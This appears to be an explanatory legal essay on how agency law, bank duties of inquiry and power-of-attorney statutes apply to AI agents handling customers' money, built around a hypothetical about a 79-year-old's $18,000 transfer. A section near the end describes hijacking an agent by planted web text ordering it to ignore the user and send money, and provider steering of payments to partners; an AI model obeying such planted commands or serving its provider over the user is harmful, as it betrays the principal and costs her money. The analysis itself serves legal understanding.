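# AI agents acting under delegated authority: their duties, and when third parties may refuse their instructions

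## Principals, agents and third parties

Agency is the legal relationship in which one person acts for another and can change the other's legal position by doing so. A letting agent who signs a lease for a landlord is an agent, and so is a daughter who runs her father's bank account. The landlord and the father are their principals. Most people deal with agents every day without noticing, because a company can act only through people. For example, the assistant who takes payment in a shop is acting for the shop.

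In the last two years, software has started to do similar work. AI agents, which are programs built on AI models that carry out tasks for a user, now log in to websites, buy goods and move money. In October 2026, several of the largest US banks began blocking them. Long before this software existed, courts and legislatures made rules for people about who may act for someone else and when an outsider may decline to deal with that representative.

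In the United States, the usual starting point is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of judge-made law published by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. Courts often follow the summary but don't have to. The institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as the relationship that arises when a principal shows that she wants someone to act on her behalf and under her control, and that person agrees. The relationship is fiduciary, meaning that the agent must act for the principal's benefit, not their own.

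A principal needs protection because an agent must have some discretion to be of much use, and it can abuse that discretion. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai 2025) gives a simple case. A principal sends an agent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000, and the agent finds them for $9,000. Nothing in the instruction stops the agent from billing the full $10,000 and keeping the difference. The duty of loyalty forbids this, so the principal does not have to anticipate every such trick.

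Agency also involves a third party, the outsider who deals with the agent, such as a tenant, a widget seller or a bank. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) ask what would happen if the rules favoured principals in every respect. A principal could keep the good bargains that an agent made and disown the bad ones. Sellers would learn that they couldn't rely on agents and would stop dealing with them, so principals would lose the benefit of having agents. Principals, too, therefore gain from rules that let outsiders rely on agents. But the more safely a bank can rely on an agent, the more a principal stands to lose when the agent is dishonest.

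### Actual and apparent authority

Courts manage this tension mostly through the idea of authority, which comes in two kinds.

Actual authority is the power that the principal has in fact given the agent. Under the American Law Institute's definition, an agent has actual authority if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes from what the principal has said or done that the principal wants the act done. Section 2.02 of the Restatement, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Agency Law*, extends this authority beyond the literal instruction to acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands those objectives.

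Desai and Riedl illustrate this with an errand. At 3 p.m., an employer tells an assistant to get a document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, says it's urgent, and picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant pays $150 for FedEx, although UPS would have cost $100 and the US Postal Service $75. Desai and Riedl think the assistant probably had authority to choose FedEx, given the urgency and the lack of direction. The employer must honour the bill even if they think it's too high, because the test is whether the choice was reasonable when the assistant made it. In the earlier paper, the employer sets a limit of $100. Riedl and Desai would still let the assistant choose UPS at $95 over the post at $75, but an assistant who spent $150 would have to pay the extra $50.

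Apparent authority is the power that a third party reasonably believes an agent has because of what the principal said or did. Suppose a restaurant owner has let her manager order wine from the same merchant for years and has paid every bill. She then tells the manager not to place any order over $500. The next day he orders $2,000 worth, and the merchant, who doesn't know about the limit, delivers it. The manager had no actual authority to place that order, but the owner still owes the merchant $2,000 because her conduct led the merchant to trust him. She can try to recover her loss from the manager.

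The third party's belief that the agent has authority must be traceable to the principal. The Ninth Circuit's *Apparent Agency*, a model instruction for juries in federal courts in the western United States, states that apparent agency can "never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent". A man who rings a bank and says that he is a customer's nephew and looks after her money creates no authority by saying so, however convincing he is. The instruction is also somewhat stricter than the Restatement's definition, because the third party must show that it was harmed by relying on the appearance of authority, as well as that its belief was reasonable.

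Under another section of the Restatement, a person who never held anyone out as an agent can still be liable to a third party who justifiably acted on the belief that someone was her agent and suffered a loss as a result. This applies if she carelessly caused the belief, or knew of it and took no reasonable steps to correct it. The rule could matter to people who share their passwords.

### How authority ends

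A principal can revoke an agent's actual authority at any time, even if she promised not to, and the revocation takes effect once the agent has notice of it. Powers given as security, such as a lender's power to sell a borrower's collateral, are an exception. The agent can also resign.

The principal's death also ends the agent's actual authority, but under the Restatement this happens only when the agent has notice of the death. The termination affects a third party only when the third party has notice too. If a nephew pays his aunt's gas bill the morning after she dies, before anyone has told him, neither he nor the bank has done anything wrong.

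Loss of capacity is much harder to date than death. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement, the agent's authority ends when the agent has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has found the principal to lack capacity. The Montana Legislature's *Circumstances that terminate agency not coupled with interest* (2023) lists the principal's "incapacity to contract" beside revocation and death as grounds that end an agency for everyone who has notice of them, and does not require the incapacity to be permanent. Under either rule, an old person who appointed an agent because she expected to lose her faculties would lose the agent when she needed one. The Restatement therefore lets a written instrument provide that the agent's authority survives the loss or begins with it. A power of attorney, a document in which a principal names an agent and states what the agent may do, often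 contains such a term.

Authority for a single task ends when the agent has done the task. The nearest statutory wording is in the Montana Legislature's *Circumstances that terminate agency*, under which an agency ends when its term expires or on the "extinction" of its subject. For example, an agency to sell a car has no subject left once the car is sold. Authority also lapses if circumstances change so much that the agent should reasonably conclude the principal would no longer agree.

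None of these events ends apparent authority by itself. It lasts until the third party can no longer reasonably believe that the agent is authorised, which in practice usually means until somebody tells it. Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026), effective from May 2026, lets an account owner appoint a "delegate" to use the account online. If the owner dismisses the delegate, the delegate's authority at the bank ends only after the bank has had a reasonable opportunity to act on the news. For the owner's death or incapacity, the agreement refers to written notice from a reliable source such as a court. If an aunt dismisses her nephew as delegate on Friday night and tells only him, he may still be able to move her money on Saturday, and the bank may be entitled to let him.

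### What an AI agent is, and how it gets in

Riedl and Desai reserve the term "AI agent" for a system that changes something outside itself in pursuit of an objective. The objective can come from the developer, the user or both. The system runs in a loop, observing its surroundings, acting, observing the result and acting again. Asked for a holiday plan, an AI agent books the flights, whereas a language model on its own only produces a written plan.

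Current consumer agents run more or less permanently. Muse, which Meta launched in September 2026, continues a task after the user closes the app and asks for approval before sending a message or completing a purchase, according to The Paypers' *Meta launches Muse AI agent with Stripe link checkout*. Dots, OpenAI's equivalent, have their own computers in the cloud and can operate around the clock. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026) reports that OpenAI released them to $20-a-month subscribers on 2 December and describes them as less likely than before to ask for permission that the user has already given. This is convenient, but much then depends on how the software interprets an old instruction.

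Calling software an "agent" does not determine its legal status. Desai and Riedl consider it a mistake to equate an AI agent with a human agent, partly because a program cannot give the consent that the legal definition requires. The rules above may still apply indirectly, through the user or the provider (the company that builds or operates the software).

How much a bank can tell about an AI agent depends on how the agent logs in. The crudest way is with the user's own password. Bonifacic (2026), in *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*, reported that Dots can sign in to websites with passwords the user has saved, subject to rules about when to ask for approval. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) announced a similar feature using the password manager 1Password. Meta stores the passwords separately, where Muse cannot access them directly, which should help prevent leaks but doesn't change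 what the bank receives at login. The bank's systems cannot distinguish such a login from the customer's own, according to the National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026). The agent gets all of the customer's permissions, with no limits of its own and no separate audit trail.

Wells Fargo gives each human delegate a separate username and password, and the owner can restrict a delegate to viewing the account. The bank can therefore tell a delegate from the owner and lock out one without the other. Agency law has a well-developed doctrine for the undisclosed principal, where the third party deals with an agent without knowing that the agent acts for someone else. When an AI agent logs in with the principal's password, the situation is reversed, because the bank thinks it is dealing with the principal and doesn't know that an agent is acting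 for her.

Whether the customer has authorised what the agent does once it has access is a separate question. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* cites a banking source who told Reuters that nobody can automatically call such activity unauthorised when the customer shared the login voluntarily. However, IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* notes that letting an AI agent into an account differs from approving everything it then does there. Wells Fargo has tried to settle the point by contract. Its *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) warns customers that from 24 November the bank may treat requests sent through an outside AI tool as if they came directly from the customer.

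Banks prefer to offer limited connections. Citigroup lets customers share account data through approved "open banking" providers, which fetch balances and transactions over a dedicated channel with the customer's consent. The broker Charles Schwab is developing connections through which an AI tool could check balances and do research. Neither arrangement allows the software to move money. According to IBTimes UK, Schwab's connections will use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI applications to outside tools, but Schwab, not the protocol, makes them read-only. Schwab could presumably loosen that restriction.

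For shopping, a third route is a payment credential issued for the AI agent. Muse pays with a one-time card number that Link, a checkout service from the payments company Stripe, generates for each purchase. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a wallet, built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, from which AI agents can pay without access to the real card details and with a security check on every purchase. Mastercard offers "Agentic Tokens", credentials that carry permissions and limits set by the user. A thief can do far less with a stolen one-time number than with a stolen bank password. But a card credential is a way of paying shops, and to move a user's savings to a better account, the AI agent generally needs her password at present.

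### Mrs Ortiz's $18,000

Mrs Ortiz is 79 and has $60,000 in her bank account. Her bank receives an instruction to send $18,000 to a payee she has never paid. In version A, the instruction comes from her nephew, who holds her power of attorney. In version B, it comes from an AI agent that has her password. She told the agent to pay her bills and put spare cash where it earns more.

In version A the bank can read the document, question the nephew and ring Mrs Ortiz. It can't easily find out what the money is for, because the wording that lets the nephew pay a roofer is probably the same wording he would cite if the payee were his friend.

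In version B the bank has a correct password and, unless it has detected the software some other way, no reason to think that anyone but Mrs Ortiz is there. Suppose that the ordinary test of actual authority applied. Paying the electricity bill is obviously within her instruction. Moving money to an insured savings account at another bank probably is too, as a step necessary to what she asked for. Money sent to an obscure crypto lender offering 9% also "earns more", but a reasonable person who knew that the payment was 30% of a 79-year-old's balance would doubt that she meant this. Whether the $18,000 is spare depends on which bills are coming.

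The sums involved in an honest version B are modest. According to the National Law Review, checking accounts pay roughly 0.1% on average, compared with 3.3% to 5% elsewhere. At those rates, $18,000 earns $18 a year if it stays in checking and $594 to $900 if it moves.

The bank can err by obeying a disloyal agent or by refusing a loyal one. If it refuses an honest transfer in version B and the money sits still for a year, Mrs Ortiz loses $576 to $882 in interest. If it obeys a dishonest one, she may lose $18,000. Counting only her money, and assuming she could recover none of what was stolen, refusing is better for her once the chance of theft passes about 3% to 5%. I wouldn't rely on that threshold in version A, where the payment might be the deposit on a place in a care home, because the harm from losing the place doesn't depend on interest rates.

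An AI agent can also be disloyal in ways that don't look like theft. Riedl and Desai worry about an agent that buys an item for $450 when it could have paid $425, because its provider has a deal with the more expensive seller. Similarly, an agent could move the $18,000 to a partner's account paying 3.3% when 5% was available. This would cost Mrs Ortiz $306 a year, and the bank would see nothing odd about the payment.

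A bank can be liable for either mistake. If it pays on an instruction nobody authorised, it may have to repay the $18,000, and an agent's dishonesty can mean that the agent had no authority for the payment. If it turns away a valid power of attorney, a court in many US states can order it to accept the document and pay the other side's legal fees. In version B it is harder to say who would have to pay in either case, because Mrs Ortiz handed over the password herself and it is unclear whether the software using it is legally her agent.

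## How an agent's dishonesty removes its authority

If a nephew uses a power of attorney to steal from his aunt, an English court can make her bank put the money back, even though the document is still valid and the bank may have followed every procedure. Lord Leggatt (2023) explained why in *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC*, writing for a unanimous UK Supreme Court. Mrs Philipp lost her case, but to show why, he first had to work out why customers in earlier cases had won.

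A bank owes its customer whatever is in her account and must pay it out as she directs. If her order is clear and valid and she has the money, the bank has a strict duty to carry it out promptly, however unwise the payment looks. It may debit her account only for payments she has authorised. When somebody else gives the order, both the bank's duty to pay and its right to debit her account depend on that person's authority.

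Actual authority depends on what the principal and agent agreed. In theory a principal could agree to let her agent cheat her, but Leggatt thought it "inconceivable that any sane person would ever agree" to that. Courts therefore read a condition of honesty into the appointment. An agent who orders a payment to enrich himself at the principal's expense has no actual authority to order it, even if the document appointing him covers payments of that size and kind.

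An agent's dishonesty doesn't remove its apparent authority, because that authority rests on what the principal told the bank. If Mrs Ortiz signed a document naming her nephew as her agent, his private intentions don't change what she signed. A bank that pays him in good faith can usually still debit her account.

This protection lasts only while the bank's reliance is reasonable. A bank is "on inquiry" when it is aware of facts that would make a reasonable person check the agent's authority before acting. In Leggatt's summary, that means reasonable grounds for believing that the agent is trying to defraud the customer. The bank must then hold the payment and find out whether the customer authorised it. If it pays without checking and the agent turns out to be defrauding the customer, the bank has broken its duty of care. It also cannot debit the account, because the agent had neither actual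 nor apparent authority.

A customer who sues her bank for damages has to show that its failure to make inquiries caused her loss, for example that a phone call would have exposed the fraud, but she doesn't have to show this if she asks the bank to restore her balance. In *Moorwand Ltd v Gareth Anthony Hamblin & Ors* (2026), Lord Justice Foxton explained that a bank that should have made inquiries and didn't has nothing to rely on, so it can't argue that the answers would have reassured it. The customer's own carelessness doesn't reduce a claim to restore her balance either. The judge also suggested that if the agent turns out to have been authorised, the debit probably stands, even though a careful bank would have made inquiries first.

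### From the Rolls-Royce to Singularis

Sir Harold Reckitt went abroad in the 1920s and left his affairs to his solicitor, Lord Terrington, under a power of attorney that let him sign cheques. Sir Harold told his bank that this power applied "without restriction". Lord Terrington bought himself a Rolls-Royce with one of the cheques, which the sellers accepted without asking questions. In 1929 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that Sir Harold could recover the money from the sellers. Viscount Sumner didn't believe that anyone would trust an agent so far as to mean "without restriction" literally.

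Lord Terrington had also made out cheques to himself and paid them into his own account at Midland Bank. Sir Harold sued Midland too and won in 1933, because the bank had made no inquiry even though it could see that an agent was paying his own debt with his principal's money.

An older decision went the other way. In 1904 the Court of Appeal held a group of insurers to a guarantee that their underwriter had issued to prop up an insolvent company in which he had a financial interest. Lord Collins thought business would be impossible if people had to investigate the motives of every agent they dealt with. Leggatt accepted this as a good reason to protect an outsider who suspects nothing, which apparent authority does, but he didn't accept that it gave the underwriter real authority to cheat the people he worked for.

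The modern rule is named after Quincecare, a company that borrowed money from Barclays to buy four chemist's shops. Its chairman had the money sent through a firm of solicitors to the United States and kept it. When Barclays sued for repayment, Quincecare argued that the bank should never have obeyed the chairman. In 1988 Mr Justice Steyn decided that a banker must not carry out an order while he has reasonable grounds for believing that it is an attempt to misappropriate the company's funds. Quincecare still lost, because nothing in the chairman's history should have alerted the bank.

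Leggatt kept Steyn's conclusion but rejected his reasons. Steyn had assumed that the dishonest chairman's order was valid, so the bank's duty to obey it conflicted with its duty to take care. He settled the conflict by a compromise between preventing fraud and letting banks get on with their work. Leggatt saw no conflict, because a thief's order is not valid. The choice of reasons affects how far the rule reaches. A judge could extend a compromise between policies to any customer whom criminals had deceived, and the Court of Appeal had accepted that the rule might cover Mrs Philipp.

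Singularis was the first customer to win under the Quincecare rule. Its sole shareholder and chairman, Mr Al Sanea, had ordered the investment bank Daiwa to pay the company's money to his other businesses. According to Conventus Law (2019), Daiwa's senior managers knew that he and his group were in dire financial trouble. Unexplained funds had appeared in the Singularis account after his own accounts were frozen, and he justified one large payment with an expense agreement that nobody had mentioned before. Rose, the trial judge, found that Daiwa's staff were honest but had missed "many obvious, even glaring, signs" of fraud. White & Case's *UK Supreme Court upholds first successful claim for breach of the Quincecare* (2019) adds that she cut the damages by 25% because Mr Al Sanea and the company's inactive directors were partly to blame. The same cut would reduce Mrs Ortiz's damages from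 $18,000 to $13,500. If she asked the bank to restore her balance instead of claiming damages, she should get the full $18,000.

### Why Mrs Philipp lost

In 2018 criminals posing as fraud investigators persuaded Mrs Philipp and her husband to move their savings to "safe accounts". She went to a Barclays branch twice and ordered transfers of £400,000 and £300,000 to companies in the United Arab Emirates. Each time the bank rang her to check, and she confirmed the transfer. The couple had also refused to cooperate with a police officer who came to warn them. They lost £700,000, most of their life savings.

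Her lawyers argued that Barclays had reasonable grounds to believe she was being defrauded, and so should not have paid. But a bank inquires to find out whether the customer authorised the payment, and Barclays already knew that she had. She intended to send the money, though for a false reason. The deception gave her a claim against the criminals but did not cancel her order to the bank. Leggatt thought Parliament should decide whether banks must reimburse people in her position. It had just passed a limited reimbursement scheme, which does not cover international payments.

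Leggatt left open the possibility that a bank should not carry out an order if it knows something that would make the customer withdraw it. The judge in Ryan, a 1978 Australian case, had thought so. This could apply when the police have warned the bank and the customer doesn't know about the warning. It couldn't help Mrs Philipp with her first two payments, because she knew the amounts, the country and the payees as well as the bank did. Someone whose AI agent chooses the payee may know none of these things, so the reasoning that defeated Mrs Philipp would not apply well to them.

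Barclays refused a third payment, of £250,000, after the police contacted it. Its terms allowed it to decline an order that it reasonably thought was connected to fraud. Without such a term, a bank that refuses its customer's valid order takes a risk. In a New Zealand case, Westpac refused a payment because it reasonably believed that paying would make it an accomplice to a breach of trust. It had to show that paying would in fact have made it an accomplice, and it couldn't.

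### How much a bank must notice

Judges and scholars agree that a bank can't rely on an agent it knows to be dishonest. They disagree about whether it can if it didn't know of the dishonesty but should have suspected it.

The Hong Kong Court of Final Appeal was lenient towards third parties in a 2010 case about Akai, an electronics company whose chief executive had committed it to a transaction with a bank. Lord Neuberger held that the bank could rely on the chief executive's apparent authority unless it knew he had none, or its belief in his authority was dishonest or irrational. He reasoned that people in business need to be able to rely on what others tell them. He added that someone who makes a false statement can't defend himself by saying that the listener could have checked.

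The Privy Council, a London court that hears appeals from some Commonwealth countries and British territories, rejected that test in 2019. In *East Asia v PT Satria*, an Indonesian firm agreed to buy a Bermudian holding company's only asset, a subsidiary with the rights to a geothermal site in Bali. The buyer knew that only the board could approve the sale but never asked for evidence that it had. The two directors behind the deal had a financial interest in it and personally promised to compensate the buyer if their assurances proved false, although neither owned shares in the companies. The judges held that someone who fails to make the inquiries a reasonable person would have made in the circumstances can't rely on apparent authority. Neuberger's comparison with false statements doesn't fit this case, because the company had never told the buyer anything definite about these directors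 that it could take at face value.

The lower court had found that the buyer would lose if the test was what a reasonable person would have asked, but win if the test was only whether the buyer's belief was dishonest or irrational. Leggatt adopted the reasonable-inquiry test for England.

Peter Watts, the main editor of the leading English textbook on agency, thinks both tests address the wrong question about banks. On the Oxford Law Blogs, he points out that a bank gets its authority to pay directly from the customer, who has told it to follow a particular person's directions. If that person turns dishonest, he loses his own authority, but the bank doesn't necessarily lose its authority too. Watts would let the bank obey unless it actually knows of the dishonesty or deliberately avoids finding out about it, because customers don't expect banks to use discretion about payments. In Bankside's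 *Quincecare in the Hong Kong Court of Final Appeal*, he adds an argument from fairness: the customer picked the agent and trusted him with the account, so a bank would have no reason to agree to carry the risk of his dishonesty.

Leggatt agreed that a customer can give her bank authority directly. But he would not read an ordinary mandate as an instruction to follow orders that the agent has neither actual nor apparent authority to give. A customer who wants that has to say so in the contract. He saw no reason to treat banks differently from other third parties, and thought a test of reasonableness could allow for the speed and volume of banks' work.

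Watts has a point about who chose the agent, but his test would work poorly where no human at the bank looks at a payment before it goes out. Actual knowledge would then be very hard to find, and the customer would bear nearly every loss from a dishonest agent. He does allow that a bank might be liable if someone inside it knew all the facts and inexcusably failed to act, but that exception also depends on a human's knowledge.

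### Warning signs

Steyn listed the considerations in 1988, and Leggatt repeated them: the customer's standing, how well the bank knows the person giving the order, the amount, the need for speed, any unusual features, and how easily the bank could check.

A payment that visibly benefits the agent is the classic warning sign. MinterEllison's *Liability of Hong Kong banks acting on dishonest payment instructions* (2023) describes a case against Citibank in which the signatories of an Indonesian insurer's account drained it in the 1990s, largely by paying themselves. No single payment was decisive, but the bank was on inquiry once a pattern had emerged. Judges have described the threshold for suspicion as a serious or real possibility of fraud, even if fraud is not probable. Mere unease isn't enough, and a bank isn't expected to act as an amateur detective.

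Ian Bergson, a barrister who appeared for Barclays in Philipp, argues in *Tacking fraud* (2026) that a bank has no free-standing duty to investigate its customers' agents and must inquire only when facts it already knows call for it. He admits that the test looks circular, since a court decides whether the bank should have asked by considering whether a reasonable bank would have asked. He replies that judges have consistently looked first for something that triggered the need to ask.

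The Court of Appeal took the same view in *Giwa v JNFX Ltd* (2025). Mr Giwa was buying dollars for a client from a currency firm, where his contact signed himself "Head of Global Markets". After several late payments, he asked the firm's directors to confirm the next deal, and one of them did. The firm later argued that he should have checked the man's authority more thoroughly. The court doubted that he had any reason to check, and thought that asking the directors was enough in any case. The person to ask is therefore the principal. In the Bermudian case, the buyer had relied on assurances from the two directors whose authority was in question.

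It is hard to predict how a court will read a given set of signs. In Moorwand, fraudsters used a stolen identity to open a company's account with an electronic money firm, and a member of the firm's staff remarked that one utility bill "looks fake". The fraudsters then persuaded a couple to pay in £160,000, most of which went to Bitcoin, a luxury watch dealer and a car business within ten days. The trial judge held that the firm was not on inquiry, but the High Court held that it was. In July 2026 the Court of Appeal restored the trial judge's decision because it had been open to him on the evidence. Foxton said the trial judge's view of the evidence was favourable to the firm, and that he would have let the High Court judge's opposite conclusion stand if she or he had been deciding the point afresh.

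### American rules

US law has no single equivalent of Philipp, but the American Law Institute's Restatement reaches a similar result through its definitions. An agent who steals from his principal can't reasonably believe that the principal wants him to, so he has no actual authority to do it. A third party has notice of a fact if she has reason to know it, even if she doesn't know it, and she then can't reasonably rely on the agent's appearance of authority. This notice rule is close to the Privy Council's test.

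Section 3-307 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that almost every state has adopted in some version, lists warning signs for cheques. It applies to anyone who takes a cheque from a person they know is an agent or other fiduciary. If the agent has made out the principal's cheque to the taker, the taker has notice of a breach of duty when they know that the cheque pays the agent's personal debt or that the deal is for the agent's personal benefit. The sellers of the Rolls-Royce would probably lose under this section too, assuming they knew who the car was for.

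A cheque that the agent makes out to himself is treated more leniently. The taker then has notice only if it knows of the breach, since agents often have good reasons to pay themselves, such as wages or expenses. Midland Bank, which lost a case over such cheques in 1933, might well have won in America. So if Mrs Ortiz's nephew writes an $18,000 cheque to a car dealer for his own car, the dealer is exposed to a claim, but if he writes it to himself, the bank that takes it is probably safe. The section doesn't cover online transfers.

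The Uniform Fiduciaries Act, a 1922 model statute that a number of states adopted, comes closer to Watts's position. A bank that pays a cheque signed by a fiduciary is liable to the principal only if it actually knew of the breach, or knew enough that paying amounted to bad faith. Many states also protect people who rely on a power of attorney without actual knowledge that something is wrong. An American bank can therefore sometimes let a debit stand on facts that would require an English bank to reverse it.

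### Error, hijacking and steering

Leggatt approved the English textbook's formulation that an agent has authority only "to act honestly in pursuit of the interests of the principal". A human agent who steals fails both parts of this test. With an AI agent, a court could leave aside whether software can be dishonest and ask whose interests the payment served. Assuming the court would treat the software's orders like a human agent's, the answer depends on what went wrong.

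An error is the simplest case. Mrs Ortiz's AI agent overlooks a property tax bill, concludes that $18,000 is spare and locks it up in a one-year deposit. Nobody has acted against her. A human assistant who made the same mistake would have actual authority if his reading of the instruction was reasonable. If it wasn't, he would have exceeded his instructions, but the bank could usually rely on apparent authority because it would have little reason to suspect a problem. The bank's position might be different if the software paid the same electricity bill 40 times in an hour. Leggatt's summary of the Quincecare rule mentions only attempts to defraud, but his limit on apparent authority covers any reason to believe that the agent lacks authority. A bank that noticed the 40 payments therefore couldn't safely assume that it was protected just because nobody was trying to steal from her.

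A criminal can hijack an AI agent by planting text in a web page or message that the agent reads. Sometimes the text is a lie, such as a false notice that the electricity company has changed its bank details. This is like an honest assistant paying a forged invoice. He believes he is paying his employer's bill, so he has probably kept his authority, and his employer is in much the same position as Mrs Philipp.

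But the text can also be a command to ignore the user and send $18,000 to a certain account. No sensible assistant takes orders from a web page, so the comparison fails. The order comes from the criminal, whom Mrs Ortiz never authorised to do anything, and who is using her software much as a thief uses a stolen signature stamp. On that view there is no actual authority, though not because any agent was disloyal. The distinction could be hard to apply, since the software receives lies and commands as text, and a planted message may contain both.

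Steering by the provider is the closest to ordinary dishonesty, because people at the company can decide that the software should favour a partner's savings account over one that pays more. If they don't tell Mrs Ortiz, the company is using her trust for its own profit, as Lord Terrington did. The wrong is much milder, because she still owns the $18,000 and loses only some of the interest. If the provider discloses the arrangement and she accepts it, there is no deceit and her permission may well cover the transfer.

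Even undisclosed steering would rarely put her bank on inquiry, because a transfer to a savings account looks sensible. That changes if the bank is itself the partner paying the commission, because it then knows why the software chose the account. Watts, who is generally protective of banks, thinks a bank may have to disobey an order that benefits it substantially if a reasonable bank would realise that the person giving the order was dishonest.

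No court appears to have applied Philipp or its American counterparts to any of these situations. The underlying assumption that an AI agent's order legally counts as an agent's order is also untested.

### Whether better monitoring creates more duties

In the leading cases, people handled the payment instructions. Quincecare's chairman telephoned a man at the bank's Hull branch, and Daiwa's staff approved Mr Al Sanea's payments. Most payments are now processed without anyone looking at them, and in Moorwand the firm suggested on appeal that the payments in dispute had gone through automatically. Foxton declined to decide whether the Quincecare duty applies in the same form to automatic payments, or whether a bank must monitor them by algorithm, because neither side had raised this at trial.

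In Bergson's view, a bank has no duty to buy fraud-detection software, because its duty to inquire depends on what it knows. This doesn't mean a bank may ignore software it already has. In a 2015 case, Lord Sumption treated a bank as knowing whatever it would know if it reasonably understood the information "in [its] hands", which seems to include an alert on its own system. Similarly, Foxton accepted that a breach of the money-laundering rules doesn't itself put a bank on inquiry, but that the facts behind the breach can count.

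This gives banks an awkward incentive to monitor less, because a bank that detects more suspicious payments may be liable for more of them. How far its liability grows depends on how accurate the alerts are. Suppose a bank handles a million payments a day, 100 of them fraudulent, and its software catches 90 of these but also flags 1% of the honest ones. It will flag about 10,000 payments, fewer than one in a hundred of them fraudulent. It would be hard to say that each alert gives the bank reasonable grounds to believe the payment is fraudulent. If the software wrongly flagged only one honest payment in 10,000, nearly half of the flagged payments would be frauds, and a bank that paid them without asking would be in a weak position. So better monitoring probably does widen what puts a bank on inquiry, once the alerts are precise enough to be useful evidence about a particular payment.

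A bank that detects an AI agent also learns that the orders may not be its customer's. While it believes that Mrs Ortiz is at the keyboard, it is in the position Barclays was in with Mrs Philipp, and there is no agent's authority for it to check.

### Deciding the two payments

In version A, an English bank should pay the $18,000. Mrs Ortiz told the bank in writing that her nephew may act for her, and if her roof needed replacing, a large payment to a new payee would be expected. The sum is 30% of her balance, which might make a careful employee uneasy, but that doesn't justify refusing the payment. Most American banks would have even less reason to refuse.

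The answer could be the opposite if the payee is the nephew himself or a dealer selling him a car, or if this is the fourth such payment since spring. An English bank would then have reasonable grounds for suspicion, and must hold the payment and ask Mrs Ortiz, not the nephew. If she can no longer understand the question, the bank will need other evidence, such as an invoice or a conversation with another relative. If it pays without checking and he was stealing, it must refund the whole $18,000.

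In Version B, the outcome depends on what the bank has noticed. If it sees only a correct password, it has no reason to question the order and should pay. Under agency law, the debit will probably stand even if a criminal had hijacked the software, because Mrs Ortiz handed over the password that made the order look like hers. Consumer-protection rules may shift the loss.

If the bank has detected the software, it should hold the payment and ask Mrs Ortiz. The nephew gets his money without a phone call because she vouched for him to the bank, but she has never told it that a program may spend her money. Apparent authority has to come from the principal, and possession of her password shows at most that she gave it to someone. A bank that pays anyway risks having to restore the money if the software lacks actual authority. The software probably has that authority if the money goes to an insured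 savings account in her name, and probably lacks it if the money goes to the lender offering 9%. At the interest rates quoted earlier, a day's delay costs her less than $2.50.

A bank can try to avoid this by contract. Wells Fargo's new terms let it treat requests from an outside AI tool as if they came directly from the customer, in an attempt to put every such customer in Mrs Philipp's position. Express wording overrides Leggatt's reading of an ordinary mandate, so a clause like this might work in England against a business, but it would also have to be fair to work against a consumer such as Mrs Ortiz.

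## Powers of attorney: the duty to accept and the grounds for refusing

Mrs Ortiz's nephew can do little with a power of attorney unless her bank will act on it. American banks once had little reason to do so, because a bank that paid out on a forged power could lose the money. In a 1994 Illinois case described by Whitton (2008), a nephew used a forged power to withdraw all of his aunt's assets from Citibank. The statute protected anyone who relied in good faith on an "agency", but the court held that a forgery doesn't create one, so the bank bore the loss.

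But a bank that refused a genuine power rarely ended up in court. Lawyers told Whitton that a principal who was still competent could get help faster by signing the bank's own form. If she was no longer competent, they generally found it quicker to ask a court to appoint a guardian than to sue the bank, even though many people sign a power of attorney to avoid needing a guardian.

A 2002 national survey asked lawyers whether they had ever had difficulty getting a third party to accept an agent's authority. Of the respondents, 63% answered "yes, occasionally", 17% "yes, frequently" and 20% "no". The 371 replies came mainly from specialists in probate and elder law, and one bad experience was enough for a "yes", so the figures don't measure the share of powers of attorney that banks refused. The survey also found that 74% of respondents wanted penalties for unreasonable refusals.

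The survey informed the *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006), a model statute from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws (NCCUSL), a body of lawyers that drafts laws for states to adopt. Whitton was the Act's Reporter, the scholar who works with the drafting committee. States including Virginia and Utah have since enacted the Act, often with changes. It requires third parties to accept an agent's authority, and in return they don't have to investigate the agent.

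### Seven days, then five

These rules apply only to an "acknowledged" power, meaning one that appears to carry a notary's confirmation of the principal's signature. A power without that confirmation can still be valid, but the Act does not penalize a bank for refusing it.

The Utah Code's *Liability for refusal to accept acknowledged power of attorney* (2025) follows the model's section 120 almost word for word. After an agent presents an acknowledged power, a bank has seven business days to accept it or ask for supporting documents. It may ask for an English translation, or for a lawyer's opinion on a point of law if it gives its reason in writing. It may also ask the agent to certify, under penalty of perjury, any fact about the principal, the agent or the power. The principal pays for the translation or opinion unless the bank asks for it late. Once the bank has what it asked for, it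 must accept the power within five business days unless it has a ground for refusing. It "may not require an additional or different form of power of attorney", such as its own.

Together, these periods can delay acceptance by 16 days. If the nephew hands in the power on a Monday, the bank can wait until Wednesday of the following week to ask for a certification. If he signs one that day, the bank has until the Wednesday after that to accept the power. The bank would have broken no rule, but the delay may be long enough to lose a place in a care home. The first period starts when the agent presents the power, and the Act sets no separate deadline for payments he orders after the bank has accepted it.

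Some states have changed the deadline rules. The Florida Statutes' *Rejecting power of attorney* (2024) presumes that four business days is a reasonable time for a bank to decide whether to accept a power for ordinary banking business, and usually requires a bank that rejects one to explain why in writing. The North Carolina General Statutes' *Liability for refusal to accept acknowledged power of attorney* keeps the seven days, but missing the deadline does not by itself count as an unreasonable refusal, so the deadline is much less useful to agents there.

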